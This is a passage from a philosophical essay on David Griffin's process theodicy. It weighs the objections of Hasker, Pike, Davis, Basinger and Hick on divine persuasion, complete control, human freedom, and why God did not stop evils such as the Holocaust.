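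Griffin must therefore assume that deviations mostly make things worse. He denies that they cancel out, saying that the self-determination of the smallest things is magnified in more complex individuals, which makes evolution less and less predictable. But an unpredictable history need not be a bad one. A better argument would be that there are many more ways to damage a complicated organism than to improve it. That is true, although natural selection eliminates much of the damage.

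He must also assume that God doesn't correct the drift, though he believes God offers every creature fresh guidance at every moment. Suppose that, after each loss in the example, God recovers one percent of the gap between the world and the ideal. The gap then never exceeds about one ten-thousandth, however long history goes on. In this example, the world would settle below half of the ideal only if God recovered less than a millionth of the gap at each step, which would make God's persuasion weaker than the creatures' tendency to stray. This is awkward for Griffin, who also credits God's persuasion with drawing atoms, cells and people out of chaos.

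Griffin answers that God's guidance aims at the best outcome possible from the current situation, rather than at a return to the original ideal, which may no longer be achievable. He developed this idea in response to Hasker, who argued that things should not have gone so wrong to begin with.

### A universe that began almost as God wanted

Hasker's objection starts from Griffin's account of how the universe began. Many physicists think that life would have been impossible if certain constants of nature had been slightly different. Griffin found this hard to reconcile with his view that the laws of nature are habits, because habits develop gradually and have exceptions, while these constants seem to have held from the start. So he suggested that God once had much more influence than now.

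According to Griffin, God usually meets resistance for two reasons. Complex individuals have more power to act independently, and everything that lasts has habits that influence what it does next. In the chaos before our universe, there were only trivial, momentary events, with almost no power to resist and no habits. God would only have had to think "Let there be X!", where X is the principles our universe needed, to produce the "quasi-coercive effects" that Edwards asked about. Once those principles took hold, they became habits that God had to compete with. Griffin thinks God can never produce such effects again as long as this universe lasts, and that it may take God thousands or even millions of years to bring about something new.

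Ted Davis (2002), in *Griffin and the nature of nature*, a message to an email discussion group, says that God's persuading the original chaos to take on such precise principles sounds "pretty coercive" to him. He thinks only a being with mastery over the created order could do it. Griffin could answer that mastery over next to nothing is not much power. But his account changes the explanation of God's weakness. An electron has hardly any more freedom than the events in the original chaos, so if God could direct those events but can't redirect an electron, the reason must be mainly the electron's habits, not its freedom.

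Griffin believes that God set the basic laws with almost no resistance, and that God's special activity brings about the major jumps in evolution, which determine what new kinds of creature appear and what can evolve from them later. Hasker infers that nature should therefore have turned out much as God wanted. He allows that creatures may sometimes have responded badly, but doubts that this explains the main sources of natural evil. He asks whether God was trying to produce "a super-antelope" and got a sabre-toothed tiger by mistake.

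Another philosopher, James Keller, suggested a better example to Hasker. Suppose God had wanted to keep working with the dinosaurs. The God of process theology could not have prevented the asteroid impact that wiped them out, whereas the God of free-will theism could have. Hasker replied that God would have been lucky to lose the dinosaurs, because early mammals were more likely to have intelligent descendants. More importantly, he added, a world of intelligent dinosaurs would still have had disease, predation, floods and earthquakes.

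Griffin answers that Hasker underestimates how much small deviations matter over time, citing the "butterfly effect", in which a tiny initial difference leads to an enormous one later. Life has been evolving for almost four billion years, and between any two major jumps a vast number of events could each deviate a little from what God wanted. Even if organisms followed God's lead closely at the jumps, the forms God could offer them were increasingly a compromise. Griffin quotes Whitehead's remark that God aims at "the best for that impasse", and that even this best may be bad.

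This is a fair answer to the objection about the sabre-toothed tiger. Some animals had long lived by hunting others when sabre-toothed cats evolved, so the best next step God could aim for may have been a better hunter rather than a grazing animal. The answer also helps to explain why God's constant guidance has not brought the world back to the ideal.

The butterfly effect helps Griffin's argument less than he thinks. It changes outcomes but doesn't tend to make them worse, since a flap of wings could prevent a storm as easily as cause one. It also gives God a way to influence large events. If tiny differences in the air can decide where a hurricane goes weeks later, God might be able to redirect it just by persuading some molecules to move very slightly differently, and Griffin believes that even molecules can deviate slightly.

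Griffin could reply that God would not know which nudge to give. The other molecules also deviate slightly, and the butterfly effect magnifies those deviations, so nobody could know in advance where the storm would go. But God could keep adjusting, just as someone balancing a broom on one palm can keep it upright with small movements without predicting how it will wobble. To rule this out, Griffin has to say that molecules are too slow to respond, as he did with the bullet.

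Griffin's reply to Hasker also doesn't cover harms that follow from the laws of nature. Hurricanes form because warm seas release heat and moisture into the air, and earthquakes happen because heat inside the planet keeps tectonic plates moving. If God chose the basic laws and met almost no resistance, it is hard to blame such things on creatures that later went astray. In 1981, before he wrote about quasi-coercive effects, Griffin listed tornadoes and earthquakes alongside cancer and polio as things we need not think God wanted. He would do better to say that any universe capable of producing life would have had such dangers. He allows for this in his reply, where he says that necessary principles, along with the freedom of creatures, help to explain natural evil.

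Hasker offers a similar defence of his own view. He says that even minor changes to the laws of nature would have ruled out life like ours, and that hurricanes bring rain to regions that would otherwise suffer permanent drought. Griffin accepts the point about rain, but replies that it excuses only a God whose options are limited. A God bound by nothing except logic could have watered the land some other way, or made creatures that did not need water. Griffin is right, but this is a different excuse from the claim that God lost control of the weather through billions of years of small deviations. On this account, God began a universe in which there would be hurricanes because the alternative was a universe without life.

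### Animals that eat one another

Griffin thinks that animal suffering is especially hard for traditional theologians to explain. Many of them say that God allows suffering so that people can develop moral and spiritual virtues, but other animals can't develop these virtues. Some suggest that animals suffer so that humans can learn compassion. Griffin points out that most of this suffering took place where no human could know about it, much of it hundreds of millions of years before humans existed. He also takes from the novel *Catch-22* the idea that an omnipotent God could have warned animals of injury without pain.

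Griffin's own explanation is that the capacity to enjoy and the capacity to suffer necessarily increase together. If so, God could not have made a deer that enjoys running through a forest but can't suffer from a broken leg. Griffin admits this is speculation, but says the same of the opposite view.

This explains why a deer can suffer, but not why other animals have to eat it. In *Non-human animals and process theodicy*, Chartier (2006) calls predation a special difficulty for process thinkers. He argues that they have to accept either some form of consequentialism, the view that right and wrong depend on overall results, or several factual claims that may be true but are disputable.

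Consequentialism is tempting here. Griffin believes that God draws evolution toward richer experience, and a lion's rich experience depends on the deaths of many antelopes. A consequentialist can say that the result justifies those deaths. People who reject consequentialism may object that God should not promote one creature's flourishing in ways that harm another. They could try to defend God on factual grounds, for example by claiming that prey animals suffer less than they seem to, or that hunting developed against God's wishes and God has had to make the best of it since.

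Griffin can't easily claim that predation was only a wrong turn, because he agreed with Hasker that nothing like the ecosystem we know could exist without extensive predation, and added that this was relevant to his own theodicy. He seems committed to saying that the animals we have were worth the suffering it took to produce and feed them. In the 1981 essay, he said he could not imagine concluding that it would have been better if life had never emerged. But he also said that each of us has to answer that question for ourselves, and that fortunate people like him should be aware of their bias.

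## Whether God could have made people who always choose well

Griffin holds that God coaxed human beings into existence over billions of years. Theologians sometimes ask why God did not instead create "rational saints", people with our intelligence and everything it lets us enjoy, but who never do wrong. Griffin answers that God could not do this unilaterally, because every individual has some power to determine itself, so part of what makes someone a saint has to come from that person. He sees no contradiction in a rational being who always makes the right choice, so one might exist, and God might have helped to produce it.

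If Griffin is right about self-determination, we should not expect to meet anyone who never does wrong, because even very strong persuasion by God would rarely produce such a person. Suppose that a life contains ten thousand occasions on which someone might do wrong, and that God's persuasion works equally well on each. For the person to have even a 50% chance of never doing wrong, persuasion could fail no more than about once in 14,000 occasions.

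### Premise X

Griffin's answer depends on rejecting what he calls Premise X, the claim that other beings could completely determine the condition of an actual being, including everything it does. He thinks most writers on the problem of evil take this for granted. If Premise X is true, God might determine all of a person's choices and so ensure that the person always chooses well, but if it is false, no being could do that, however powerful.

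In the 1976 book, Griffin gives two main reasons for rejecting Premise X. The first comes from Hartshorne, who argued that no being could have a monopoly of power. Griffin reasons that if God could completely determine everything in the world, God would have all the power and the world would have none in relation to God. But he thinks any actual world must consist of things with some power of their own. The second reason draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley's principle that a term needs some basis in experience to be meaningful. Griffin says he has never experienced an individual without power. He doesn't count a rock because he considers it an aggregate, not an individual.

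Nelson Pike argues in *Process Theodicy and the Concept of Power* that this standard of meaning is too strict. Nobody has ever seen a geometrical point, but we can form the idea by imagining smaller and smaller circles. Perhaps we can form the idea of a powerless individual similarly, by thinking of an ocean wave, then a child's touch on the shoulder, and so on down to no power at all. Pike adds that if calling something a powerless individual is meaningless, so is denying it, yet Griffin regards the denial as a basic truth. Griffin replies in *Actuality, Possibility, and Theodicy* that we can understand what someone means by a term without agreeing that it ultimately makes sense. That seems fair, but Griffin thereby concedes that we understand Premise X well enough to argue about it, so he needs some other reason to reject it.

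Pike objects that the monopoly argument treats power like marbles, so that if one child has them all, the others have none. But Pike and his son can both have the power to shatter the glass on Pike's desk, and God can have it too without taking it from either of them. Pike says Christians have usually meant that God could completely determine what everyone does, not that nobody else has any power. Griffin answers that some of the most important theologians did mean that nobody else has any. Luther held that God does everything, and Calvin rejected the idea of a divine power that is sometimes idle. These examples show that Hartshorne did not invent the monopoly view, but they don't count against the view, held by people like Pike, that God can keep power in reserve.

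### Having power and using it

Pike uses the example of a father and his daughter to show the difference between having a power and using it. The father could hold his daughter's arm still but lets her move it, so she has the power to move it. Or he could move his own arm but lets her move it instead. In both cases, the daughter has power even though her father could take control.

Griffin thinks arms are the wrong example, because a father who holds his daughter's arm still does not control her wish to move it, and a father who lets her lift his arm has chosen to let her. Choosing is the power that matters most to Griffin, and people can't avoid using it, because deciding not to act is also a decision. An example of complete control would need a father who could determine all his daughter's desires, feelings and decisions, and could switch this control on and off. Griffin thinks any power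 she had while the control was off would only be lent to her.

This is a better example, but it does not prove Griffin's point. An anaesthetist can stop a patient from choosing anything for an afternoon, and nobody thinks that the patient's choices on other days belong to the anaesthetist. Griffin could say that the anaesthetist only interrupts the patient's choosing, whereas the father would take it over. He also holds that an individual is nothing more than its activity, so it could not survive while someone else did all the acting. Even if he is right, this shows only that a completely controlled thing would not be an individual, and God might still be able to replace an individual with such a thing.

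Pike also considers a creature that tries as hard as it can to decide for itself while God determines everything it does. He compares it to someone whose arm is held down by a much stronger person. Unlike a rag doll, that person still has the power to raise the arm and lacks only the chance to use it. Griffin replies that Pike's case contradicts itself, because trying is something the creature does, so God would determine the trying too. Griffin is right, since the person in Pike's comparison can keep struggling only because the stronger person controls the arm and not the effort to move it.

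Pike also suggests that an omnipotent being might be able to determine some of a person's activities but not all of them, perhaps where the person walks but not what the person says. Such a being could exist even if Premise X were false. This may be Pike's most damaging suggestion, and Griffin's reply does not answer it. To prevent a murder, God would only have to determine one of the murderer's decisions, and the murderer could still contribute a good deal to everything else. Griffin might reply that a decision is a single act, which God and the creature can't divide between them, but he would have to argue for this further claim.

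### Who has to prove what

Pike and Griffin each think the other bears the burden of proof. Pike asks for "some whisper of evidence" that complete control is impossible. He points out that Whitehead offered his theory as a generalization to test against experience, not as true by definition. Davis, in *God the mad scientist*, also finds no good argument in the 1976 book that complete control is impossible. He adds that God might be completely determining us and everything we experience without our knowing it.

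Griffin answers Pike much as he answered Davis in 1981, by pointing out that nobody has ever met a completely controlled individual. He also says that we can't decide whether complete control is logically possible until we have said what an individual is, just as we can't work out what is possible for living things without knowing some biology.

The burden of proof depends on the claim. Atheists who argue that evil disproves God's existence have to show that God could have prevented it, so they need either Premise X or Pike's more modest idea of partial control. Griffin can reasonably ask them to defend whichever they use. But he also claims that the traditional idea of omnipotence is incoherent, and he has to prove that. Nobody has met a completely controlled individual, which is a reason for doubt but does not show that the idea of one is contradictory. Griffin admits that the disagreement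 may be "finally semantic", because by "power of our own" he means power that nobody else can completely control. If so, Pike can accept his use of the phrase and still ask whether creatures have that kind of power.

### Four quantities that rise together

Someone could accept that God can't completely control people and still ask why God gave them so much power to misbehave. Griffin thinks that electrons determine themselves slightly, and they do more or less what God wants. He imagines a critic asking why God did not keep human beings on a "shorter leash" as well. His answer is that four things necessarily rise together:

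1. how much good a creature can enjoy;
2. how much it can suffer;
3. how far it can determine itself;
4. how much it can affect others, whether it helps or harms them.

In Griffin's view, a creature that can enjoy far more than an electron must also be able to suffer more, stray further from what God wants and affect others more. God could have made people less able to stray only by making them less able to enjoy. Griffin thinks this also helps explain why there is so much human misery, since the creatures that can suffer most are also the most able to go wrong. This rule may be part of God's own nature, like God's love, which God did not choose but does not resist. Griffin does not think anyone imposed it on God.

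Griffin's evidence comes from comparing simpler and more complex living things. He thinks that fleas can enjoy and suffer more than single-celled organisms, dogs more than fleas, people more than dogs, and normal adults more than babies. Griffin (1979) similarly writes in *Intrinsic Values and the Problem of Evil* that people can enjoy things that cats cannot, have much more freedom, and can do others much more good and much more harm.

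The same essay distinguishes three kinds of enjoyment, which suggest a better argument than the one from species. Some enjoyment comes mainly from what we receive, such as the warmth of a fire on a cold night. Some comes from striving and achieving, as in mountain climbing. And some comes from expecting to benefit others, as when a father enjoys the thought that his work will make his children happy. A climber who made no effort would not have achieved anything, and a father who could not affect his children could not contribute to their happiness. So, for achievement and for helping others, what people can enjoy seems connected to how much power they have.

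John Roth, another contributor to *Encountering Evil*, asked for evidence that a greater capacity for enjoyment necessarily brings a greater capacity for suffering. Griffin replied that the two go together everywhere we look, so it is reasonable to suggest that they must. But this pattern may have a local explanation. On Earth, pleasure and pain both depend on nervous systems that natural selection shaped, and pain helped animals avoid injury. That could be why the two capacities increased together here, so the pattern tells us little about what would be possible elsewhere.

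Even on Earth, the four quantities do not always rise in proportion. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain and can still enjoy food and music, though they are not a clear exception to Griffin's rule because they can suffer in other ways. The power to influence others is a bigger problem for the rule. People today can destroy cities and people twenty thousand years ago could not, but there is no reason to think we can enjoy life thousands of times more than they could. Griffin could reply that early humans already had the ability to develop weapons that destroy cities. But then how dangerous people become depends partly on the materials available to them, and people on a planet without uranium might have had the same joys and fewer ways to kill one another.

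The four quantities also concern people's power to do wrong, not their inclination to do it. Someone who could steal but hardly ever wants to is as free as someone who fights the temptation every day. So God might have drawn evolution toward creatures that were as free as we are but much kinder. Griffin would probably reply that God tried, and that human cruelty is one way evolution strayed from what God wanted. That is consistent with his theory, but then God's excuse is that creatures resisted, and the four quantities don't explain why people are as cruel as they are.

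### Responsible but not indictable

In Griffin's view, God could not have made people who were sure to choose well, but could have called off the evolutionary advance before creatures as complex as human beings emerged. Griffin therefore holds God responsible, though not indictable, for what people have done.

One of Griffin's two reasons for not blaming God is that creatures always share the responsibility. That reason is not enough, because someone can be only partly responsible and still deserve blame. If a man leaves a loaded gun in a playground and a child fires it, people will blame the man even though he didn't pull the trigger.

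Griffin's argument must therefore rest mainly on his other reason, which depends on his view that the absence of a possible good is also an evil. Davis quotes a passage from *Process Theology*, which Griffin wrote with John Cobb. The passage calls this evil unnecessary triviality and contrasts it with discord, which includes physical and mental suffering. A God who took no risks and left the world in chaos would have avoided discord only by accepting triviality.

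Griffin supports this by comparing God's decision to the decision to have children. Parents know that their child will suffer and may hurt others, yet we do not usually blame them for having the child.

This shows that it can be permissible to bring someone into a dangerous world. But Griffin makes the stronger claim that God would have been indictable for failing to bring forth creatures with valuable lives, unless their existence would have made too much evil possible. Nobody blames a couple for staying childless, however happy their children might have been. If the comparison holds, God was free to stop at simpler creatures, and Griffin can't say that God's goodness required taking the risk.

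Parents also face a different decision from God's. They know roughly how human lives go, they can't choose to have a child of a less dangerous species, and they can't undo the decision once the child is born. God could have stopped at animals such as deer or dogs. As Hasker points out, God could also let the world revert to a less evolved state if human freedom did too much harm.

A closer comparison is a couple who know that any child of theirs has an unusually high chance of becoming a murderer. Before deciding whether they were right to have a child, we would want to know how high the chance was and how good the child's life was otherwise likely to be. Nobody, including Griffin, can give such figures for humanity. Griffin relies on his judgment that human life has been worth the suffering it involves, and on the idea that God shares all of that suffering. Sharing a danger makes it harder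 to accuse someone of indifference, but it does not make the danger acceptable, just as the risk to a speeding driver does not justify the risk to the passengers.

Davis compares Griffin's God to a mad scientist who makes a monster he can't control and hopes it will behave. If the monster does more evil than good, he says, the scientist is indictable. He asks us to imagine that ten years from now all human beings die cursing God after years of terrible suffering. Griffin had written that no future, however bad, could cancel the worth of the goodness people had already enjoyed. But a life or a history can contain real goodness and still have more evil than good, and Davis complains that Griffin provides no way to weigh the two.

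Davis's test makes blame depend too much on luck. A surgeon who recommends a sensible operation is not to blame if the patient dies, and a drunk driver who gets home safely still did something wrong. Process theologians believe God does not know how history will end, so a fairer test is whether the risk was reasonable when God took it. By that standard, if the scientist had no good reason to expect the monster to behave, he is at fault whatever the monster goes on to do. Griffin would need to say what reason God had, before human beings existed, to expect more good than evil from them.

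### Whether free-will theists are in the same position

Hasker argues that, on human wrongdoing, Griffin's theory has no advantage over free-will theism. Griffin may think that some freedom is unavoidable, but human freedom is not, because in his theory God chose to draw the world toward creatures who had it. Free-will theists also say that God chose to create people who were free to do terrible things, so both sides have to say that the choice was worth the risk.

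Griffin replies that he had always held God responsible in this sense. He cares about which alternatives God had. The God he believes in could have creatures with human joys and human dangers, or creatures with neither. A God limited only by logic could also have made creatures who enjoyed everything we enjoy and always did the best thing, while wrongly believing they were free. Free-will theists have to explain why God did not create them.

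Hasker objects that this would involve deception on a massive scale. If God may give people an illusion of freedom, he asks, why not an illusion of knowledge or love, or a private paradise in each person's mind? He then considers a version without deception, in which people are content to be able to act on their own inclinations and do not believe they have any further freedom. But free-will theists do not accept that such people could have everything of value that we have. Many think that people God controlled could not be morally responsible or have a genuine personal relationship with God.

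Griffin grants that deceiving people would be morally questionable. But he says that refusing to deceive them is also questionable if it leads to all the horrors that people have inflicted on one another. The God of traditional theism is "damned if He does, damned if He doesn't." Griffin's own God does not face this dilemma, because humanlike creatures without freedom are impossible on his theory.

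### The hypnotist

Griffin develops this argument with an example from John Hick, who believed that God's limits are self-imposed, as Griffin notes in *A Critique of John H. Hick's Theodicy*. Hick imagined a hypnotist whose suggestion makes a patient loving and trusting, both toward other people and toward the hypnotist. Everyone else would admire the patient's attitudes, but the hypnotist would value them less, knowing that the patient had not formed them freely. Hick concluded that God, for the same reason, would want people to love God freely.

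Griffin concludes instead from the same example that only the hypnotist loses anything. If God had made people who always loved one another and believed they did so freely, they would enjoy their love as much as we enjoy ours. They would even have the "smug satisfaction" of praising themselves for their virtue. Only God would know that their love wasn't free. Hick's God therefore exposed people to murder, war and starvation to gain love that was really free, and Griffin doubts that this gain could justify the harm.

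This is a strong objection to anyone who says God gave people freedom so that he could enjoy their free response. It is weaker against someone who thinks freedom is good for the people who have it. A woman whose husband only pretends to love her may never find out, and may be as happy as if he meant it. Most of us would still think she was missing something she cared about. Griffin measures value by what creatures experience, so he can't count this as a loss to her. Hasker can, and could therefore say that everyone in a completely controlled world would be missing something, not only God. He would still have to show that this loss is worse than all the crimes such control would prevent.

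The argument also weakens Griffin's claim about the four quantities. If people could enjoy the feeling of achievement just as much without really being free, then enjoying achievement does not require freedom. He can still say that such people are impossible because every individual has some freedom. But then the link between enjoyment and freedom depends on his theory of individuals, and the examples of the climber and the father no longer support that link independently.

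Griffin raises another difficulty for the objection about deception. Hick believed that God deliberately leaves it unclear whether God exists, because otherwise the duty to obey God would be too obvious for people to be really free. Griffin asks why God may hide something so important when hiding it leads to most of the evil in human history, but may not hide the truth about freedom when hiding it would prevent that evil. Hick could reply that leaving people uncertain is different from giving them a false belief, which is true, though the difference may not matter much to the victims of that evil.

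### The disappointed Calvinist and the compliant child

Hasker suspects that anyone who argues like Griffin is a "disappointed Calvinist". Calvinists believe that God determines everything that happens. Hasker says Griffin seems to accept a world with free creatures only as second best to one in which God determines everything.

Griffin replies that he was arguing within his opponents' assumptions. They think a completely controlled world is possible, so he asks why their God did not choose it. He himself thinks such a world is impossible and sees no sense in calling the actual world second best to it. This is a legitimate way to argue, since people can show that a view has awkward consequences without holding it.

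Still, we can compare something impossible with what we have, as a doctor can wish for a painless cure while knowing there isn't one. According to Davis, Griffin and Cobb treat enjoyment as the only thing good in itself. If a controlled world would contain as much enjoyment as ours and none of the atrocities, it would be better by that standard, even if nobody could create it. Hasker is therefore probably right about what Griffin's values imply. But this does not make Griffin's theory inconsistent, and it gives him no reason to become a Calvinist, because he thinks Calvinists are wrong about what God can do.

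Hasker argues that most process theists would not really prefer a controlled world. He asks us to imagine that we are about to have our first child and can choose between two kinds. One would always do and be exactly what we wanted, without any effort from us and without feeling controlled. The other would be an ordinary child, who could resist us, act against its own interests and cause us a great deal of pain. Hasker hopes that most people would choose the ordinary child, because the other child's choices would really be the parents' own.

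Many people would agree with him, but in his example the parents themselves accept the risk of being hurt. If the ordinary child would instead grow up to kill someone else's child, the parents' preference for a child with a will of its own would matter much less, and the other family might reasonably think it shouldn't matter at all. Griffin could make the same point with the hypnotist, who gets love that is really free while other people suffer for it.

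Hasker also gives parents only two children to choose from. They might prefer a third, who could be lazy, rude and disobedient but could never bring themselves to torture anyone. Most people already find torture unthinkable, and nobody regards them as puppets for that reason, which weakens the objection Hasker might make that this child would be less free. Griffin can say that God wanted everyone to be like this but had no way to guarantee it. Hasker has to explain why a God who could have guaranteed it left some people capable of torture.

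## Whether a God able to stop Hitler would have had to

A God who left people capable of torture and murder might still step in when they were about to commit them. Hasker concedes that process theology has its most promising claim to an advantage here. Process theists hold that God is already doing everything possible, so they don't have to explain, as free-will theists do, why God so often does nothing. Griffin raises the hardest example in a passage Hasker quotes, where he doubts that freedom is worth "running the risk of having creatures such as Hitler".

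### Hitler's mind and Hitler's heart

Griffin's God could have offered Hitler a better aim at every moment of his life, and Hitler could have refused it every time. The offers would probably have become worse as his earlier choices ruled out better aims. As a young man who wanted to be a painter, he had many good lives open to him, but by 1941 the best that God could offer him may have been a moment of doubt.

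Stopping Hitler's heart would not have required his agreement, because nobody decides to keep their heart beating. But Griffin's theory gives God no easy way to stop it. God has no hand to squeeze a heart with, and a heart presumably has no mind of its own to persuade, so God would have to persuade its cells instead. A small patch of pacemaker cells starts each heartbeat, and other cells can take over if those fail. God would have to persuade all of them to stop at about the same time, and Griffin thinks cells respond to God much too slowly for that.

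This excuse is weaker for stopping a heart than for diverting a bullet. Bullets never swerve around people, but hearts stop without warning every day, so God would not need the cells to do anything new. Griffin has to say that God can't get cells to do even what they sometimes do anyway.

God might also have worked through someone else. In November 1939 a carpenter named Georg Elser hid a time bomb in a Munich beer hall where Hitler was due to speak. Fog kept Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he left early to catch a train. The bomb went off thirteen minutes later and killed eight people. On Griffin's theory, God could have encouraged Elser, if killing Hitler was the best option left, but could not have cleared the fog. An omnipotent God could have cleared it without interfering with anyone's freedom.

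### Overriding freedom for a moment

Free-will theists believe that God gave people their freedom, so God could presumably suspend it for a moment. Basinger (1991), in *Process Theism Versus Free-Will Theism*, quotes Griffin's clearest statement of the objection. God could occasionally violate someone's freedom to prevent an especially horrible evil. If human beings are free by definition, the person would not really be human during those moments, but Griffin thinks "this would be a small price to pay". Spelled out, the argument is:

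1. The God of free-will theism could override one person's freedom for a moment.
2. Doing so would sometimes prevent an enormous evil at very little cost.
3. A perfectly good being would prevent an enormous evil if it could do so at very little cost.
4. Nobody prevented the Holocaust.
5. So the God of free-will theism, if perfectly good, does not exist.

Griffin thought history supported him. In his replies to the other contributors to *Encountering Evil*, he pointed out that in the Bible God's chosen people keep losing, their prophets are stoned, and Jesus is crucified. He saw no sign in this record, or in the two thousand years since, that God has controlling power, and he thought any decent being with such power would have stopped much of what has happened. John Roth had mocked Griffin's God as one whose best was to let ten thousand Jews a day go up in smoke at Auschwitz. Griffin answered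 that Roth preferred a God who could have prevented the Holocaust and didn't. This is a strong reply about which God deserves worship, but it does not refute Roth, who avoids the argument by denying that God is perfectly good.

Basinger considers this the strongest challenge to free-will theism. He and his brother Randall offered three replies:

- God may already be intervening as much as significant human freedom allows.
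- It is not enough to find a choice that God could have vetoed. Critics would have to show that a whole world with such vetoes in it would contain significantly more good than ours.
- God may respect each person so much that God seldom, if ever, overrides a decision that matters in that person's own life, even when many others suffer for it.

Nobody can disprove the claim that God already intervenes as much as possible, since we don't hear about massacres that never happened. But people could make the same claim in a world with ten Holocausts. The demand to compare whole worlds is fair in principle, because a change in one place may do harm in another, but nobody imposes it on human beings. If a man watches a child drown in a shallow pond, we blame him without working out how history would have gone if he had stepped in.

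The appeal to respect is harder to accept. Hitler's decisions mattered in his own life, but his murders took away all the decisions his victims had yet to make. The appeal also covers only cases in which God would have to change someone's mind. Respect for Hitler's freedom gave God no reason to leave the fog over Munich. For cases like that, free-will theists need a different reason for God not to intervene, such as the value of an orderly natural world.

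Griffin granted that the brothers' replies might keep free-will theism from being proved false, but thought few people would find them convincing. Basinger agreed that free-will theists are on the defensive on this issue, and that the process explanation follows much more naturally from its underlying theory. But he denied that this made the process explanation more plausible overall, because he did not find the theory itself plausible. He recalled stepping on a thin piece of plywood and falling six feet, with no sense of contributing to the fall. He added that everything he had seen make a choice, including his cat, had a central nervous system. Griffin could agree about the fall, because he thinks a falling body behaves as an aggregate. The point about nervous systems is stronger, because it leaves Basinger with no reason to think that electrons or cells decide anything.

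Basinger is right that a convenient explanation still has to be true. If God was unable to stop Hitler, God's failure to do so needs no further justification, but Griffin still has to show that God was unable.

### Hasker's four propositions

Hasker's defence consists of four propositions. The first is that God's failure to intervene is a serious difficulty only if it is clear that God sometimes ought to intervene and doesn't. He says our wish for help is not enough to show this, just as our shock at seeing one animal kill another is not enough to show that nature is badly made. Griffin asks how clear it has to be. If critics must remove every possible doubt, they can never succeed, because God might always have a reason that only God knows. Griffin thinks they need only show that God probably should have intervened. That is the right standard for anyone who argues only that such a God probably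 doesn't exist.

Hasker next argues that frequent intervention would defeat many of God's purposes in creation. A natural order that needed constant repairs, as Newton thought the planets did, would be a failure. If God blocked every wrong act, nobody would be free to do wrong. People would also have much less reason to form communities, since communities exist partly to encourage good behavior and restrain evil. Griffin replies that most critics do not ask God to block every wrong act. People who became atheists because of the Holocaust usually say only that God should have prevented evils on that scale. Hasker does not claim that his argument rules out all intervention, so it does not answer their complaint.

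John Hick had tried to use a slippery slope argument to explain why God does not remove the worst evils. "Worst" is relative, so if God removed those evils, people would see the next worst as the worst and demand that God remove them too. There would be "nowhere to stop, short of a divinely arranged paradise", and Hick believed that people could not develop morally in a paradise.

Griffin thought this argument made God look unwise. Parents strike a fairly good balance between protecting their children so much that they never grow up and exposing them to dangers that may kill them. A perfectly wise God should be able to do at least as well. Griffin also suspected that a somewhat safer world would produce more virtue than ours, since many people give up fighting evil because it seems hopeless.

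Hick is probably right that people would go on complaining. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, and today fewer than one in twenty do. Parents who lose a child now grieve no less, and everyone wants the remaining deaths to stop. But nobody concludes that saving the others was pointless. Hick could say that people reduced these deaths by their own efforts, which is what he thinks God wanted. That would be a reason for God to leave medicine to us, but it is a separate argument from the claim that God would have nowhere to stop intervening.

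The lack of an obvious stopping point doesn't show that God should not start preventing evils. Nobody can prove that a town's speed limit should be 50 rather than 51, but that doesn't mean the town should have no limit. Hick's argument would also excuse a much worse world than ours. If there had been two Holocausts, someone could have argued against preventing one because people would then just complain about the other.

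Hick might say that God has already found the right balance and that we are no better at judging it than small children are at judging their parents. This is his best reply, but the comparison fits poorly. Parents let children take risks mainly for the children's own good, and a child murdered at Auschwitz could not learn from it. Griffin asks whether evil doesn't simply crush many people instead of improving them.

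Hasker says in his third proposition that critics must identify specific kinds of cases in which God ought to intervene. If they can't, he thinks they should defer to God's infinite wisdom about when to act. He suspects that God could not intervene often enough to make a real difference to the overall balance of good and evil without undermining the purposes of creation.

Griffin responds by listing the Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide, wars, great natural disasters, mass starvation, the sexual abuse of children, and long and painful illnesses. He also includes a scene from Dostoevsky in which a soldier uses his pistol to make a baby laugh and then shoots the baby in front of its mother. If God had prevented that, Griffin says, the balance of good and evil in the mother's life would have been very different. The same goes for the millions who lost someone in the First World War, which he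 considered senseless.

Griffin is right that an act can be worth doing even if it hardly changes the total. Firefighters rescue people from burning houses even though one rescue won't affect the national death rate. But his list is too long, because a God who prevented all wars, starvation and painful illness would intervene all the time, and Hasker's argument about frequent intervention would apply. Griffin's case is stronger if he asks only about a few extreme events, such as genocides.

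Griffin also objects that Hasker cannot fairly appeal to God's wisdom, because the dispute is about whether a wise, good and all-powerful God exists. Griffin (2000), in *On Hasker's Defense of his Parity Claim*, adds that the appeal would be fair if we already knew that Hasker's God existed. A patient with good reason to trust her surgeon can sensibly accept a decision she doesn't understand, but she can't use his skill to reassure someone who suspects that he never went to medical school. So the appeal may help believers who have other reasons to believe, but it should not move anyone whose doubts about God come from the Holocaust.

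### Evils that serve no purpose

Hasker expects critics to say that God should at least prevent all gratuitous evils, meaning those God could prevent without causing an equal or greater evil or losing a good that would outweigh them. His last proposition is that this can't be the rule. If we knew God followed it, we could be certain that any evil that happened was leading to a greater good or preventing another evil at least as bad. Preventing it ourselves would never make the world better and might well make it worse. We would lose much of our motivation to fight evil, though God wanted us to be responsible people.

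Griffin answers that the rule concerns what a good God would do, not what we would know about it, so Hasker has changed the subject. He also says that if God allows certain evils so that people will take responsibility for fighting them, those evils serve a purpose and are not gratuitous. Hasker would then be defending a more complicated version of the rule he claims to reject.

Hasker has a good reply to the charge that such evils are not really gratuitous. A driving instructor has to let learners make some mistakes, but could prevent any particular one without spoiling the course. In the same way, God might need to allow some pointless evils even though no single one is needed. This justifies the policy of allowing them without justifying each evil. But a good instructor still grabs the wheel when the car is heading for a crowd, and Hasker needs to explain why God's policy has no such exception.

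Griffin's point about knowledge is also stronger than it looks, because God could have acted without anyone finding out. Hitler was 52 in the summer of 1941. If he had died of a heart attack, people would not have thought it a miracle, and nobody would have become less motivated to fight evil. Hasker could reply that he is worried about what believers conclude from their theology, even if God acts in secret. But someone can believe that God would stop a genocide without believing that God stops every pointless evil.

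### A mother who only persuades

The philosophers Peter Hare and Edward Madden had attacked process theology, arguing that a good and powerful God would leave people some freedom but would use more coercion than seems to be at work in the world. Using only persuasion doesn't excuse a mother whose child develops terrible habits, they said, because parents sometimes have a duty to coerce.

The theologian Dalton Baldwin answered Hare and Madden in *Evil and Persuasive Power* (1973). He accepts that human societies need compulsion, and notes that Whitehead did too. But he thinks this compulsion consists of rewards and penalties, as when a mother spanks a child for running into the street or a school board fires a teacher. He doubts that more of it would have given God what Hare and Madden wanted, because no penalty can guarantee a free choice, and martyrs have defied even the threat of death.

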